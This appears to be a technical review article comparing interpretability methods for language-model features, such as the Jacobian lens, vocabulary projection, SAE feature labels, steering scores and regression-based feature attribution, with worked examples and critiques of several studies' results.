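*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the AI platform Hugging Face, compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue it sensibly, a model has to identify the animal as a spider. In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gave possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, before body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

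Beyond that single prompt, Gurnee and colleagues compared the two lenses on six sets of prompts, each of which required some unstated intermediate concept. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept more reliably than the logit lens on all six, though only modestly so on two. They also tested the tuned lens, an older method that trains a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final output. The tuned lens tended to skip to the answer. On a prompt where the intermediate step was "Mars" and the answer was "red", it gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the model, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Every intermediate concept in this comparison was a single token, which favors the Jacobian lens.

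A word might appear in a readout but play no part in the computation. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one lens vector with another inside the model. On a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the replacement produced the correct answer for the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The lens vectors therefore often match something that later layers use, though many of the replacements failed.

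Of the three lenses, the Jacobian lens is the worst at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they want to see the intermediate steps. Someone who labels a feature by what it promotes could therefore mean the next word or words the model may use much later, and the two can differ.

### What the lens shows about SAE features

Most of these experiments concern whole activations or the lens vectors themselves. Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to SAE features and measured how sharply each feature's scores peaked on a few tokens. Features with sharp peaks fell into two groups.

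Some features represent an abstract concept. One, which the usual pipeline had labelled "numeric constraints and ranges", has "limits", "Limit" and the Spanish "lím" among the tokens it promotes most. It is active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane". These phrases are close in meaning to the promoted tokens, even though the word "limit" seldom comes next.

Gurnee and colleagues call the others motor features, because these features push the model to produce a particular token immediately. To count as one, a feature had to have the actual next token among its top ten lens tokens in more than 10% of its strongest activations. This threshold is lenient, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled definition of the boundary between the two groups.

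Most features had no sharp peak. At most about 15% of non-motor features passed the threshold, and the share was lower in many layers. Those that failed included a feature for the loop variable in a countdown loop and another for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. These have clear input-centric labels, but their top lens tokens are unrelated to their apparent meaning. Such features presumably affect the output, since the model needs to format citations and write working loops, but a ranked list of words is a bad way to describe that effect.

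### What a list of words leaves out

Some concepts that are easy to put into words don't fit into one token. On a prompt that required the unstated concept of photosynthesis, the closest the Jacobian lens came was the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that led up to the word and stopped just before it. They averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages and compared this average with those for other words to get a direction for each word. This lens found "photosynthesis", and its performance held up for concepts of up to four tokens. However, someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes gives the answer instead of the intermediate steps.

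Readouts from the Jacobian lens are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or contain such content in a form the lens can't read.

Because the lens relies on derivatives, it can also miss effects that occur only when the feature is unusually active. If a later neuron responds only when the feature's activation exceeds 5, and the activation stays below 3 on every prompt in the average, the derivative through that neuron is zero. TokenChange has the opposite problem, since it can count effects that never occur in ordinary text.

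Averaging also hides differences between contexts. In the toy model, suppose the later layers leave the vector $(1, 0)$ unchanged in half of all contexts and swap its two numbers in the other half. The average matrix turns it into $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the scores are 1 for "war", 0 for "peace" and 1 for "tea". The lens therefore shows a tie between "war" and "tea", although in every context one of them scores clearly higher than the other. If the feature raised a word's score in half of the contexts and lowered it by the same amount in the rest, the lens would give that word a score of zero.

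Gurnee and colleagues found a case in which the readout stayed much the same while the effect changed. They gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, without naming the language, and set it various tasks on them. The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often whatever the task. They then swapped the lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French". The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The pattern held across eight passages. A researcher who saw only "Spanish" in the readout couldn't have known whether the model was using that vector for the task.

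In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 63 prompts that each implied a country without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. The model had to name either that country or a different one. When they removed the lens vector for "France" from an early part of the range of layers where readouts make sense, the model could still name France when asked to, but it was about five times as likely to name France by mistake when asked to avoid it. Removing the vector from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The earlier vector therefore seems to have helped the model keep the word out of its answer, even though the lens would describe that vector by the word "France".

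"Promotes France" is at best an incomplete description of the vector. On average across ordinary text, the vector makes the word "France" more likely, but when a prompt asks the model to avoid the word, later layers use the vector to make it less likely.

### Effects on other features

Every method so far describes a feature by the words it promotes, but much of what a feature does is to activate or suppress other features. An attribution graph shows these links for a single prompt. Its nodes include the features that are active on the prompt, and its edges estimate how much each one contributes to those that come later. In a simplified form, the strength of the edge from an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

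$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,\big(w_t \cdot J_p\, d_s\big).$$

The earlier feature has activation $a_s$ and writes its decoder vector $d_s$. The Jacobian $J_p$, computed on this one prompt, maps that vector to the later layer, where the encoder vector $w_t$ determines how strongly the mapped vector pushes feature $t$ towards activating. Researchers often hold the attention pattern fixed in this calculation, which makes the attention layers linear. Attribution patching uses similar derivatives to estimate, with little compute, how replacing some of a model's activations would change its output.

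In the toy model, $d_s = (1, 0)$ arrives as $(0, 1)$. A later feature with encoder vector $(0, 1)$ receives a push equal to $a_s$, while one with encoder vector $(1, 0)$ receives none. The output-centric description of the first feature would then be "activates the later feature with encoder vector $(0, 1)$", which doesn't mention words.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features related to Dallas activate features related to Texas. The Texas features and features labelled "say a capital" together activate features labelled "say Austin", which raise the score of "Austin".

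A "say X" label is output-centric. It is useful when a feature is active in many contexts that have little in common except that X is a likely next word. The motor features of Gurnee and colleagues are similar, but are identified by a numerical threshold. Although "say X" is worded as an instruction, a feature with this label could be a forecast, as the business feature could.

The graph can reveal steps that a list of tokens would miss. Vocabulary projection might give "Texas" as the top token for a Texas feature, although on this prompt the feature mainly helps produce "Austin". But a description based on the graph is only as good as the labels on the later features. If researchers chose the label "Texas" by reading top-activating passages, "Dallas activates Texas" is an output-centric description that contains an input-centric label. If that label is too broad or depends on the corpus,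 the new description has the same problem. Labels such as "say Austin" are safer in this respect, because researchers can check them against the model's output.

Attribution graphs also have the opposite weakness to the Jacobian lens. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a graph can show which features caused an output in a particular context, but not what a vector generally disposes the model to say. For example, a graph of "The two firms entered a bidding" might show whether the business feature makes "war" more likely directly or through a "say war" feature. The business feature might act through different features in a sentence about a price cut or a hostile takeover, and a researcher would need another graph to find out.

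## How often the two descriptions disagree

How often the two descriptions disagree depends on what counts as disagreement. One can either compare the meanings of a feature's two labels or test whether a label based on what activates the feature predicts what it promotes, and vice versa. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did both, and the problem looks more serious by one measure than by the other.

### Testing a label at both ends

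They sampled 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small. These features came from the residual stream and the MLP layers. They also sampled 2,560 MLP neurons from instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B. For each feature, they compared a label based on its top-activating text with labels from vocabulary projection, TokenChange and combinations of these methods.

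Their input test checks whether sentences written from the label activate the feature. A language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. Each sentence counts for the feature's highest activation on any of its tokens, and the label passes if

$$\bar m_{\text{activating}} > \bar m_{\text{neutral}},$$

where the two terms are the averages over the two groups of sentences.

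This test is lenient because the prompt asks for neutral sentences unrelated to the label. "Companies" would probably pass as a label for the business feature, since sentences about companies should activate it more than sentences about gardening. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes five features from one SAE, all with labels about coffee. Words chosen to fit a particular label did not activate the matching feature noticeably more than the other four. All five labels might still pass a comparison with unrelated sentences.

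A useless label's chance of passing also depends on whether it describes an SAE feature or an MLP neuron. If an SAE feature is inactive on all ten sentences, both averages are zero and the label fails. An MLP neuron nearly always has a nonzero activation, so even a useless label should pass about half the time. Comparing the pass rates of neurons and SAE features is therefore misleading.

For the output test, the researchers steer the model with the feature at four clamping values and let it continue three open-ended prompts by up to 25 tokens each, which gives 12 short texts. They produce two more sets of 12 by steering with two randomly chosen features. A language model then picks the set that matches the label, and a random guess would be right a third of the time. If the business feature's label were only "competitive business situations", the language model might pass over the texts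 about war.

Two of the four clamping values are negative, which probably adds noise. An SAE feature's activation is never negative in normal operation, and clamping the business feature to a negative value won't necessarily produce text about war.

In this table of their results, the first number is the percentage of labels that passed the input test and the second is the percentage that passed the output test. The margins of error are one to three points.

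| Label based on | Gemma-2, residual stream | Gemma-2, MLP | Llama-3.1, residual stream | Llama-3.1 Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating text | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, from combined raw data | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
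| All three, labels joined together | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

What a feature promotes is often a poor guide to what activates it. Among the three single methods, labels based on activating text did best on the input test in all four columns, and in three further sets of features from Llama-3.1 and GPT-2. The gap was sometimes very large. On GPT-2's MLP features, 39.7% of these labels passed, compared with 6.3% of those from vocabulary projection.

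An input-centric label can predict the effects of steering about as well as an output-centric one, depending on the model and the kind of feature. Output-centric labels did better for Gemma-2 and for the Llama neurons. On Llama-3.1's residual stream features, however, labels based on activating text were level with TokenChange and well ahead of vocabulary projection. On GPT-2's residual stream features, they were marginally ahead of both. These results are more mixed than the paper's own summary, which is that output-centric labels did better across all models and feature types.

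The output scores also include lucky guesses. Suppose the judge recognises the right set for a share $p$ of the labels and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$p + \frac{1-p}{3}.$$

An accuracy of 49.2% corresponds to $p = 24\%$, and 56.5% corresponds to $p = 35\%$. The best combined labels for Gemma-2's residual stream features reached 66.9%, which corresponds to only $p = 50\%$. For Gemma-2's MLP features, the accuracy of labels based on activating text was within the margin of error of guessing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP features are harder to steer with because each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually.

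For many features, neither kind of label let the judge identify the effect. Much of the failure at the output end therefore does not come from a conflict between two good descriptions.

### The gain from combining labels

Combined labels generally did better than labels from any one method. For Gemma-2's residual stream features, giving the labelling model the activating text and both lists of tokens raised the pass rates on the two tests to 66.6% and 64.9%, while no single method reached 57% on either.

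More surprisingly, evidence about outputs helped to predict inputs. On GPT-2's MLP features, adding the vocabulary projection to the activating text raised the input score from 39.7% to 51.2%, although vocabulary projection alone scored only 6.3%. Perhaps the list of promoted tokens helps the labelling model identify which of several patterns in the activating text matters. Some of the gain may come from a better prompt, because the labels based on activating text alone came mostly from existing public collections, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that combined labels were sensitive to the prompt's wording. If the rest of the gain is real, what activates a feature and what it promotes often have enough in common for one to help explain the other.

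Six graduate students also rated three kinds of label for 100 Gemma-2 features. Their ratings followed the same overall pattern as the automatic tests, although labels from vocabulary projection did slightly worse than expected on outputs. The researchers think this may be because people find it hard to spot subtle changes across many short texts.

### Sorting pairs of labels by hand

To see how the labels differed, Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the labels from activating text and from vocabulary projection for 100 SAE features in Gemma-2 2B, half from the residual stream and half from MLP layers. They sorted the pairs into four groups, shown here with an example of each:

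| Relation | Share | What activates the feature | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and fantasy | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and suspense |
| Composition | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | Bird species and wildlife | Birdwatching |
| Different | 13% | Notable places, organizations and events | Self-reflection and purpose |

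In a composition, the two labels concern different things that make sense together, such as "election" and "year". The business feature would be a composition. In an abstraction, the promoted tokens express a broader concept than the activating text. The boundaries are loose. For example, it is debatable whether birdwatching is a broader concept than birds.

By a strict standard, 59% of the pairs differ. But most of those are still clearly related, and only 13% of all pairs have no clear relation. With a sample of 100, the true figure for that last group could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also considered only labels that had passed both tests. This probably raised the share of similar pairs, because a label is more likely to pass both tests when what activates the feature resembles what it promotes.

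The closest thing to a replication is Liu, Li and colleagues' *From Input to Output* (September 2026). They used an AI agent called DAFI to write separate descriptions of each feature's inputs, its outputs, and the connection between them. The agent tested its descriptions and revised them for up to ten rounds. The input test was stricter than the earlier one, because the feature also had to stay inactive on sentences that fell just outside the description.

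Of 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2 2B, 215 ended up with input and output descriptions that both passed. Liu and colleagues sorted these with the help of a language model:

- **Equivalent (29.3%).** Both ends express the same concept. One feature is active on construction materials and promotes "mortar", "limestone" and "blocks".
- **Shift (63.7%).** The concepts differ, but the evidence supports a connection. One feature is active on tourism and promotes destinations such as "Malibu" and "Kauai".
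- **Break (7.0%).** Nothing establishes a connection. One feature is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

The share of matching pairs is lower than the 41% in the earlier study, but the two studies used different standards for a match. Liu and colleagues count a feature that is active on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" as a shift, though another reader might well call it a match. In both studies, features rarely promote something unrelated to what activates them.

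The 7% may be too low, because the agent was scored partly on finding a connection and had up to ten rounds to find one. For a feature that is active on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", it proposed that isolation evokes strongly negative feelings. That could be right, but a language model can find a link like this between almost any two concepts. A second model that re-graded the descriptions of these connections agreed with the first on 80.4% of pass-or-fail decisions.

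### Reviving dead features

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used output-centric labels to look for inputs that activate dead features. They took 1,850 features from Gemma-2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead. For each one, they had a language model write 150 sentences based on the feature's output-centric labels, and they built 1,450 short sequences from the tokens it most promotes or suppresses. They counted a feature as revived if any of these prompts activated it.

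The prompts revived 62% of the residual stream features but only 9.1% of the MLP features. A start-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough for 73% of the revived features, while the sentences worked for only 12%.

The tokens a revived feature affects seem to overlap with the tokens that activate it. This is only weak evidence that the two descriptions agree, because each feature had about 1,600 attempts and needed only one success. Running the same number of randomly chosen tokens through the model would show how much the labels contributed. A lone token at the start of a text is also an unusual input, and a feature that responds to it may play no part in how the model handles ordinary prose.

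### Scoring features as input or output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed two kinds of feature. An input feature mainly captures a pattern in the text, while an output feature has an effect on the model's writing that people can understand. They scored every feature for each role. Both scores use $L$, the list of 20 tokens at the top of the feature's vocabulary projection.

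For the input score, they took between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature, and from each one recorded the token with the highest activation. If $T$ is the collection of these tokens, the score is the share of them that also appear on the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they gave the model the prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature at that point. They then found the token on the list that the model ranked highest as the next word. Let $p$ be its probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The score is the change in a weighted probability:

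$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}.$$

The rank makes little difference in practice. A token with a probability of 0.01 can't rank below 100th, and Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is almost exactly 1 unless the probability is negligible. The output score is therefore roughly how much steering raises the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list.

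Arad and colleagues scored 100 residual stream features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, or 6,800 in total. In the first half of each network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores close to zero. In the last third, output scores were much higher and input scores were close to zero. Both scores were low in the layers between. Most features had at least one score close to zero, and only a few scored high on both.

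One of their examples is a feature in layer 8 of the smaller model. Its list begins with variants of "primary", and it is mostly active on that word, so its input score is 0.82. Its output score is 0.000005. The researchers steered with this feature while the model continued "She saw a". At medium strength, the model wrote about a teacher responsible for teaching someone's son. At high strength, it wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the word before had been "primary".

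A feature in layer 22 shows the opposite pattern, scoring 0 for input and 0.81 for output. Its list consists of forms of "hair". With the right amount of steering, the model wrote fluently about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

Steering with the "primary" feature made "school" much more likely, which makes sense because "school" often follows "primary". The feature's output score was still near zero, presumably because "school" is not among the 20 tokens on the feature's list. TokenChange might well have detected the effect, since it covers every token in the vocabulary.

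### How much follows from the definitions

Because both scores use the same list, they can give opposite results for features that do the same job. For example, two features might both activate only on "bidding" and make the model write "war". The first has a vector that points directly towards "war" in the output matrix, so its list contains "war" and "wars". "Bidding" is not on this list, so the input score is 0. If steering raises the probability of "war" from almost nothing to 0.6, the output score is about 0.6.

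The second feature's vector points towards "bidding", and later layers convert it into a prediction of "war". Its list contains "bidding", so its input score is 1. Steering doesn't make the model write "bidding", so its output score is about 0. The first feature would count as an output feature and the second as an input feature, although both have the same trigger and the same final effect. They differ only in whether the step from "bidding" to "war" happens before or after the feature writes to the residual stream.

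The input score measures whether a feature's trigger resembles its vocabulary projection, not how clear the trigger is. Even a perfectly clean detector therefore gets a low input score if it promotes words other than the ones it detects.

The two scores rarely coincide, largely because text seldom repeats a word immediately. A simple way for a feature to score high on both would be to be active on a word and then make the model write the same word next, but such a feature would do little to help a model predict text.

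The exceptions, which score high on both measures and which Arad and colleagues call hybrids, fit this account. One hybrid in layer 18 has a list that starts with variants of "contact" and includes "lenses" lower down. The feature is active on "contact" and steering with it produces "lenses", so different tokens on the list account for its two scores. Other hybrids produced "been" after "have", and "term" after "long". The "primary" feature behaves similarly, and may count as a pure input feature only because "school" fell outside its top 20.

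To check this pattern more widely, Arad and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words $x$ and $y$ occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

They compared the top token on each feature's list with the tokens that steering produced. Features with high input scores tended to produce words that commonly accompany the top token, whether their output scores were high or low. Steering with these features often produced a meaningful word other than the top token.

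Measuring a feature's trigger and effect independently is a fairer way to test whether both are clear. DAFI comes closer to doing this, and 215 of its 250 features (86%) had descriptions that passed the tests for both trigger and effect. That figure is probably too high, because the agent revised its descriptions against the same tests. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most features have only a trigger or only an effect worth describing.

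### The pattern across layers

The definitions don't require input scores to be high early in the network and output scores to be high late. In the "bidding" example, the scores suggest that early features still resemble the word the model has just read, and that late features already resemble the word it is about to write. This helps locate where in the network the conversion takes place.

The Jacobian lens gives a similar picture of the final layers but a different one of the early layers. Its readouts are noisy in the first third of the model, then show abstract concepts, and switch to the next token only in the last few layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but before the last few layers the readouts included "thoughts" and "consciousness",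 along with "halfway" and "done", which seemed to track its progress through the count.

Vocabulary projection finds clear words in the early layers, where the more elaborate Jacobian lens finds noise, probably because Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens. An early feature that detects "primary" can have a vector close to the one for "primary", so projecting it through that matrix gives back the same word. The Jacobian lens estimates the feature's effect on the model's output, which may be to promote other words or none in particular. In these layers, vocabulary projection may therefore give an input-centric description, even though researchers use it as an output-centric one.

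The middle layers are harder to interpret. Arad and colleagues suggest that features there play intermediate roles, neither closely tied to the input nor strongly promoting an output. The abstract words in the Jacobian lens's readouts support this, since a word like "halfway" may appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. But low scores could also mean that vocabulary projection is a bad way to read these layers, and the features might have clear triggers and effects that neither score can detect. Comparing vocabulary projection with the Jacobian lens on the same features in one model would help to decide between these explanations.

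### Does the output score help with steering?

The output score could be useful for choosing features to steer with, whatever it measures. To test this, Arad and colleagues had the model write 50 short continuations for each feature and counted how many tokens from the feature's list appeared in each. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per continuation across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores of at least 0.9. Choosing the same number of features at random brought no such gain. Filtering by output score also raised the average within the later layers, where it was about 0.8 before filtering. However, this measure counts the same tokens as the output score, so features with high scores were always likely to do well on it.

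AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. A language model rates whether the steered text contains the intended concept, is fluent and follows the user's instruction. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 9B, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored over 1.07 in both cases.

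Arad and colleagues call this a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing it with the lower scores for SAEs in the original AxBench paper. Over their own unfiltered results, the improvement was a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Filtering also removes some concepts from the test, and the remaining concepts may be easier to steer towards.

Liu and colleagues compared filters at every level of coverage, meaning the share of concepts that a filter keeps, using 500 concepts and layer-20 features from Gemma-2 2B. Choosing features with DAFI's descriptions gave a result 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output-score filter. These figures imply that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and it used a smaller model and averaged over all thresholds instead of picking a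 good one. Still, the benefit of the output score may not carry over to other settings.

Choosing features by their activations is also unreliable. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) studied methods that rank features by how differently they activate on two contrasting sets of text and then steer with the top 100 together. When they kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from the next hundred, some of these selections steered Gemma-2 2B better than the original top 100.

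### A weak negative correlation

Paulo and colleagues found in 2024 that features with poor input labels tend slightly to have better labels based on their effects, which also hints at a trade-off. Arad and colleagues describe this tendency as a weak negative correlation.

The correlation is measured across features, so it does not show that the two descriptions of any one feature disagree. A feature that is active on construction materials and promotes "mortar" could score well or badly on both descriptions, even though both refer to the same concept.

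Differences between layers could also produce a negative correlation without any trade-off within a layer. Suppose features in an early layer average 0.8 on the input score and 0.2 on the intervention score, features in a late layer average the reverse, and the two scores are unrelated within each layer. Pooling the layers would then give a negative correlation, because features with high input scores would mostly come from the early layer. Arad and colleagues' plot of input scores against output scores could show the same effect, since it combines features from every layer of a model. Comparing features within a single layer would show whether those that are easier to describe by what activates them are harder to describe by what they promote.

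## Why the descriptions can disagree when the feature's role is not the cause

A feature can be active whenever a model shows some behavior and still not help cause that behavior. The simplest explanation is that a second feature helps cause the behavior and tends to be active at the same time as the first.

### Two features that rise and fall together

Suppose the activations of two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Let the output $F$ be the score of the word "war", and suppose it depends only on the second feature:

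$$F(h_1, h_2) = 3h_2.$$

A researcher who has recorded only $h_1$ and the output over many texts can fit a straight line that predicts one from the other. Its slope is

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h_1,\, 3h_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(h_1)} = \frac{3 \times 0.9}{1} = 2.7.$$

The score of "war" therefore rises by 2.7 on average for each unit of $h_1$, and the texts that most activate $h_1$ will mostly be ones where "war" is a likely next word. But if the researcher raises $h_1$ by one unit and leaves $h_2$ alone, the score doesn't change.

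Suppose $h_1$ also raises the score of "merger". We would take it for a feature about war if we looked at its activations, and for one about mergers if we steered with it. This disagreement comes from the correlation with $h_2$ and has nothing to do with whether $h_1$ describes or directs, even though it resembles the gap between trigger and effect in the business feature.

The regression correctly describes ordinary text, where $h_2$ is on average 0.9 units higher and the score is 2.7 higher when $h_1$ is one unit higher. The slope describes what happens when $h_1$ and everything correlated with it vary as they normally do, whereas steering changes $h_1$ alone.

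In this case, the researcher could fix the problem by recording both features. A regression on the two together gives slopes of 0 and 3, the true effects. This works only because $h_1$ and $h_2$ do not always vary together and the researcher knew to include $h_2$. An SAE has so many features that it is easy to leave out the one that matters.

### What activations and outputs can't settle

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, worked out when this kind of evidence determines a feature's effect. They define the effect as an intervention attribution:

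$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\, \nabla F(H)\big].$$

Here $H$ is the model's activation on a prompt, $\Delta(H)$ is the edit a researcher makes to it, and $\nabla F(H)$ is the gradient, which gives how fast the output changes as each coordinate of the activation changes. The average is taken over prompts. In the example above, the gradient is always $(0, 3)$. Raising $h_1$ by one unit is the edit $(1, 0)$, so its attribution is 0, while raising $h_2$ by one unit has an attribution of 3.

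Steering applies the same edit on every prompt, whereas ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, so its edit depends on how active the feature was on that prompt.

Computing the gradient requires access to the model. Someone who has only a record of activations and outputs may be unable to work out the attribution, however carefully they analyse the record. Suppose the correlation between the two features were exactly 1, so that $h_1 = h_2$ on every text. All of the following functions would then fit the record equally well, whatever the value of $t$:

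$$F_t(h_1, h_2) = 3h_2 + t\,(h_1 - h_2).$$

The second term is zero on every text in the record. But raising $h_1$ alone by one unit changes the output by $t$, which could be any number. Guo and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever the average edit moves the activation in a direction along which the recorded activations never vary, unless we can rule out such functions in advance.

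They also checked how often this happens in practice. They had sorted their test prompts into groups with the same answer and the same length, and no group had more than eleven prompts. The activations in a group could therefore vary along at most ten directions, in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside those ten. A few prompts per answer are therefore far too few to determine the edit's effect. Larger groups would cover more directions, so an unlimited supply of text might still determine it.

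### Three ways for a regression to mislead

Researchers often find features by regression or by related statistics, such as correlations, and then steer with them. Guo and colleagues therefore compared the attribution with the change $\rho(\Delta)$ that a linear regression would predict for the same edit. They found that the gap always splits into three terms:

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e.$$

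Each of these three examples isolates one term, either the Stein residual $s$, the omitted-variable term $c$ or the edit-gradient covariance $e$. The second example is the correlated pair, and the other two come from the paper.

| Term | Output and activations | Edit | Regression predicts | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | $F = x^3$, where $x$ is −1 or 1 | Add 1 to $x$ | 1 | 3 |
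| Omitted variable | $F = 3h_2$, correlation 0.9 | Add 1 to $h_1$ | 2.7 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | $F = x^2/4$, where $x$ is 0 or 2 | Set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The Stein residual comes from curvature. The straight line through the points of $x^3$ at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points.

The omitted-variable term comes from other coordinates that change along with the one the regression uses. When $h_1$ rises by 1 in ordinary text, the pair changes by $(1, 0.9)$ on average, but the edit changes it by $(1, 0)$. The dot product of the difference, $(0, 0.9)$, with the gradient, $(0, 3)$, is 2.7, which is the whole gap.

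The edit-gradient covariance arises when the model is most sensitive on the prompts where the edit is largest. In the third example, ablation changes nothing when $x = 0$. When $x = 2$, the edit is −2 and the gradient is 1, so the attribution is −2 there and −1 on average. The regression instead multiplies the average edit, −1, by the average slope, 0.5, and gets −0.5.

The regression is correct in this last case. Ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 when $x = 2$ and does nothing when $x = 0$, which averages to −0.5. The attribution is twice as large as it should be because its calculation holds the gradient constant all the way down to zero. Attribution is exact only for very small edits, so a researcher has to check it against real edits.

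### How large the errors are

Guo and colleagues tested one SAE, at one residual stream layer, in each of four models: GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers, and the output was the log-probability of the expected answer. The regression used each feature's direction at the last token of the prompt.

The researchers first selected features with a statistical method that uses only activations and outputs. For these features, the median attribution was between 2.8% and 4.6% of the regression slope, depending on the model. They then steered by small amounts with the features that had the largest slopes. The actual effects matched the attributions almost exactly, but were typically less than 1% of what the slopes predicted.

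Because the attribution is a derivative, it is almost guaranteed to match the effect of very small steering steps. The match held up reasonably well for steering by as much as a feature's largest observed activation, and the attribution nearly always had the right sign. At five times that amount, the attribution was wrong by more than half its size for most features. Arad and colleagues steered with ten times the largest activation to compute their output scores, so a gradient might be a poor guide to such scores.

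Ablation gave a more independent test. Among ablations that had any effect, predictions from the gradient had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from the regression and 50% for random guessing. The regression did worse partly because it predicted exactly zero for any feature that was never active at the last token, and a prediction of zero counted as a wrong sign. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a real attribution but a predicted change of almost zero, nearly always because they were never active at the last token. Checking only the last position can therefore make a feature that acts earlier in the prompt look irrelevant.

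In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that the statistical method ranked first barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the correct answer. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

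The statistical methods were of some use for finding features to intervene on. Features chosen by attribution had larger effects in held-out tests than those chosen by correlation or regression slope. Attribution also did better than the more elaborate statistical method in three of the four models, but worse in Gemma-2-2B. All these comparisons concern only the expected answer, so a feature with no effect on "Turkish" could still have a large effect on the rest of the reply.

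### Reading a signal and writing one

To detect a concept, a researcher takes the dot product of the residual stream activation with a direction $w$, the detector. To promote the concept, the researcher adds a direction $a$, the steering vector, to the activation. The two directions can differ because only the detector has to cancel out everything else that varies in the activation.

Neuroscientists who decode brain recordings face the same problem. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*, distinguished a filter, which extracts a signal from the recordings, from a pattern, which shows how the signal appears in them. As an illustration, suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and another records only the noise:

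$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

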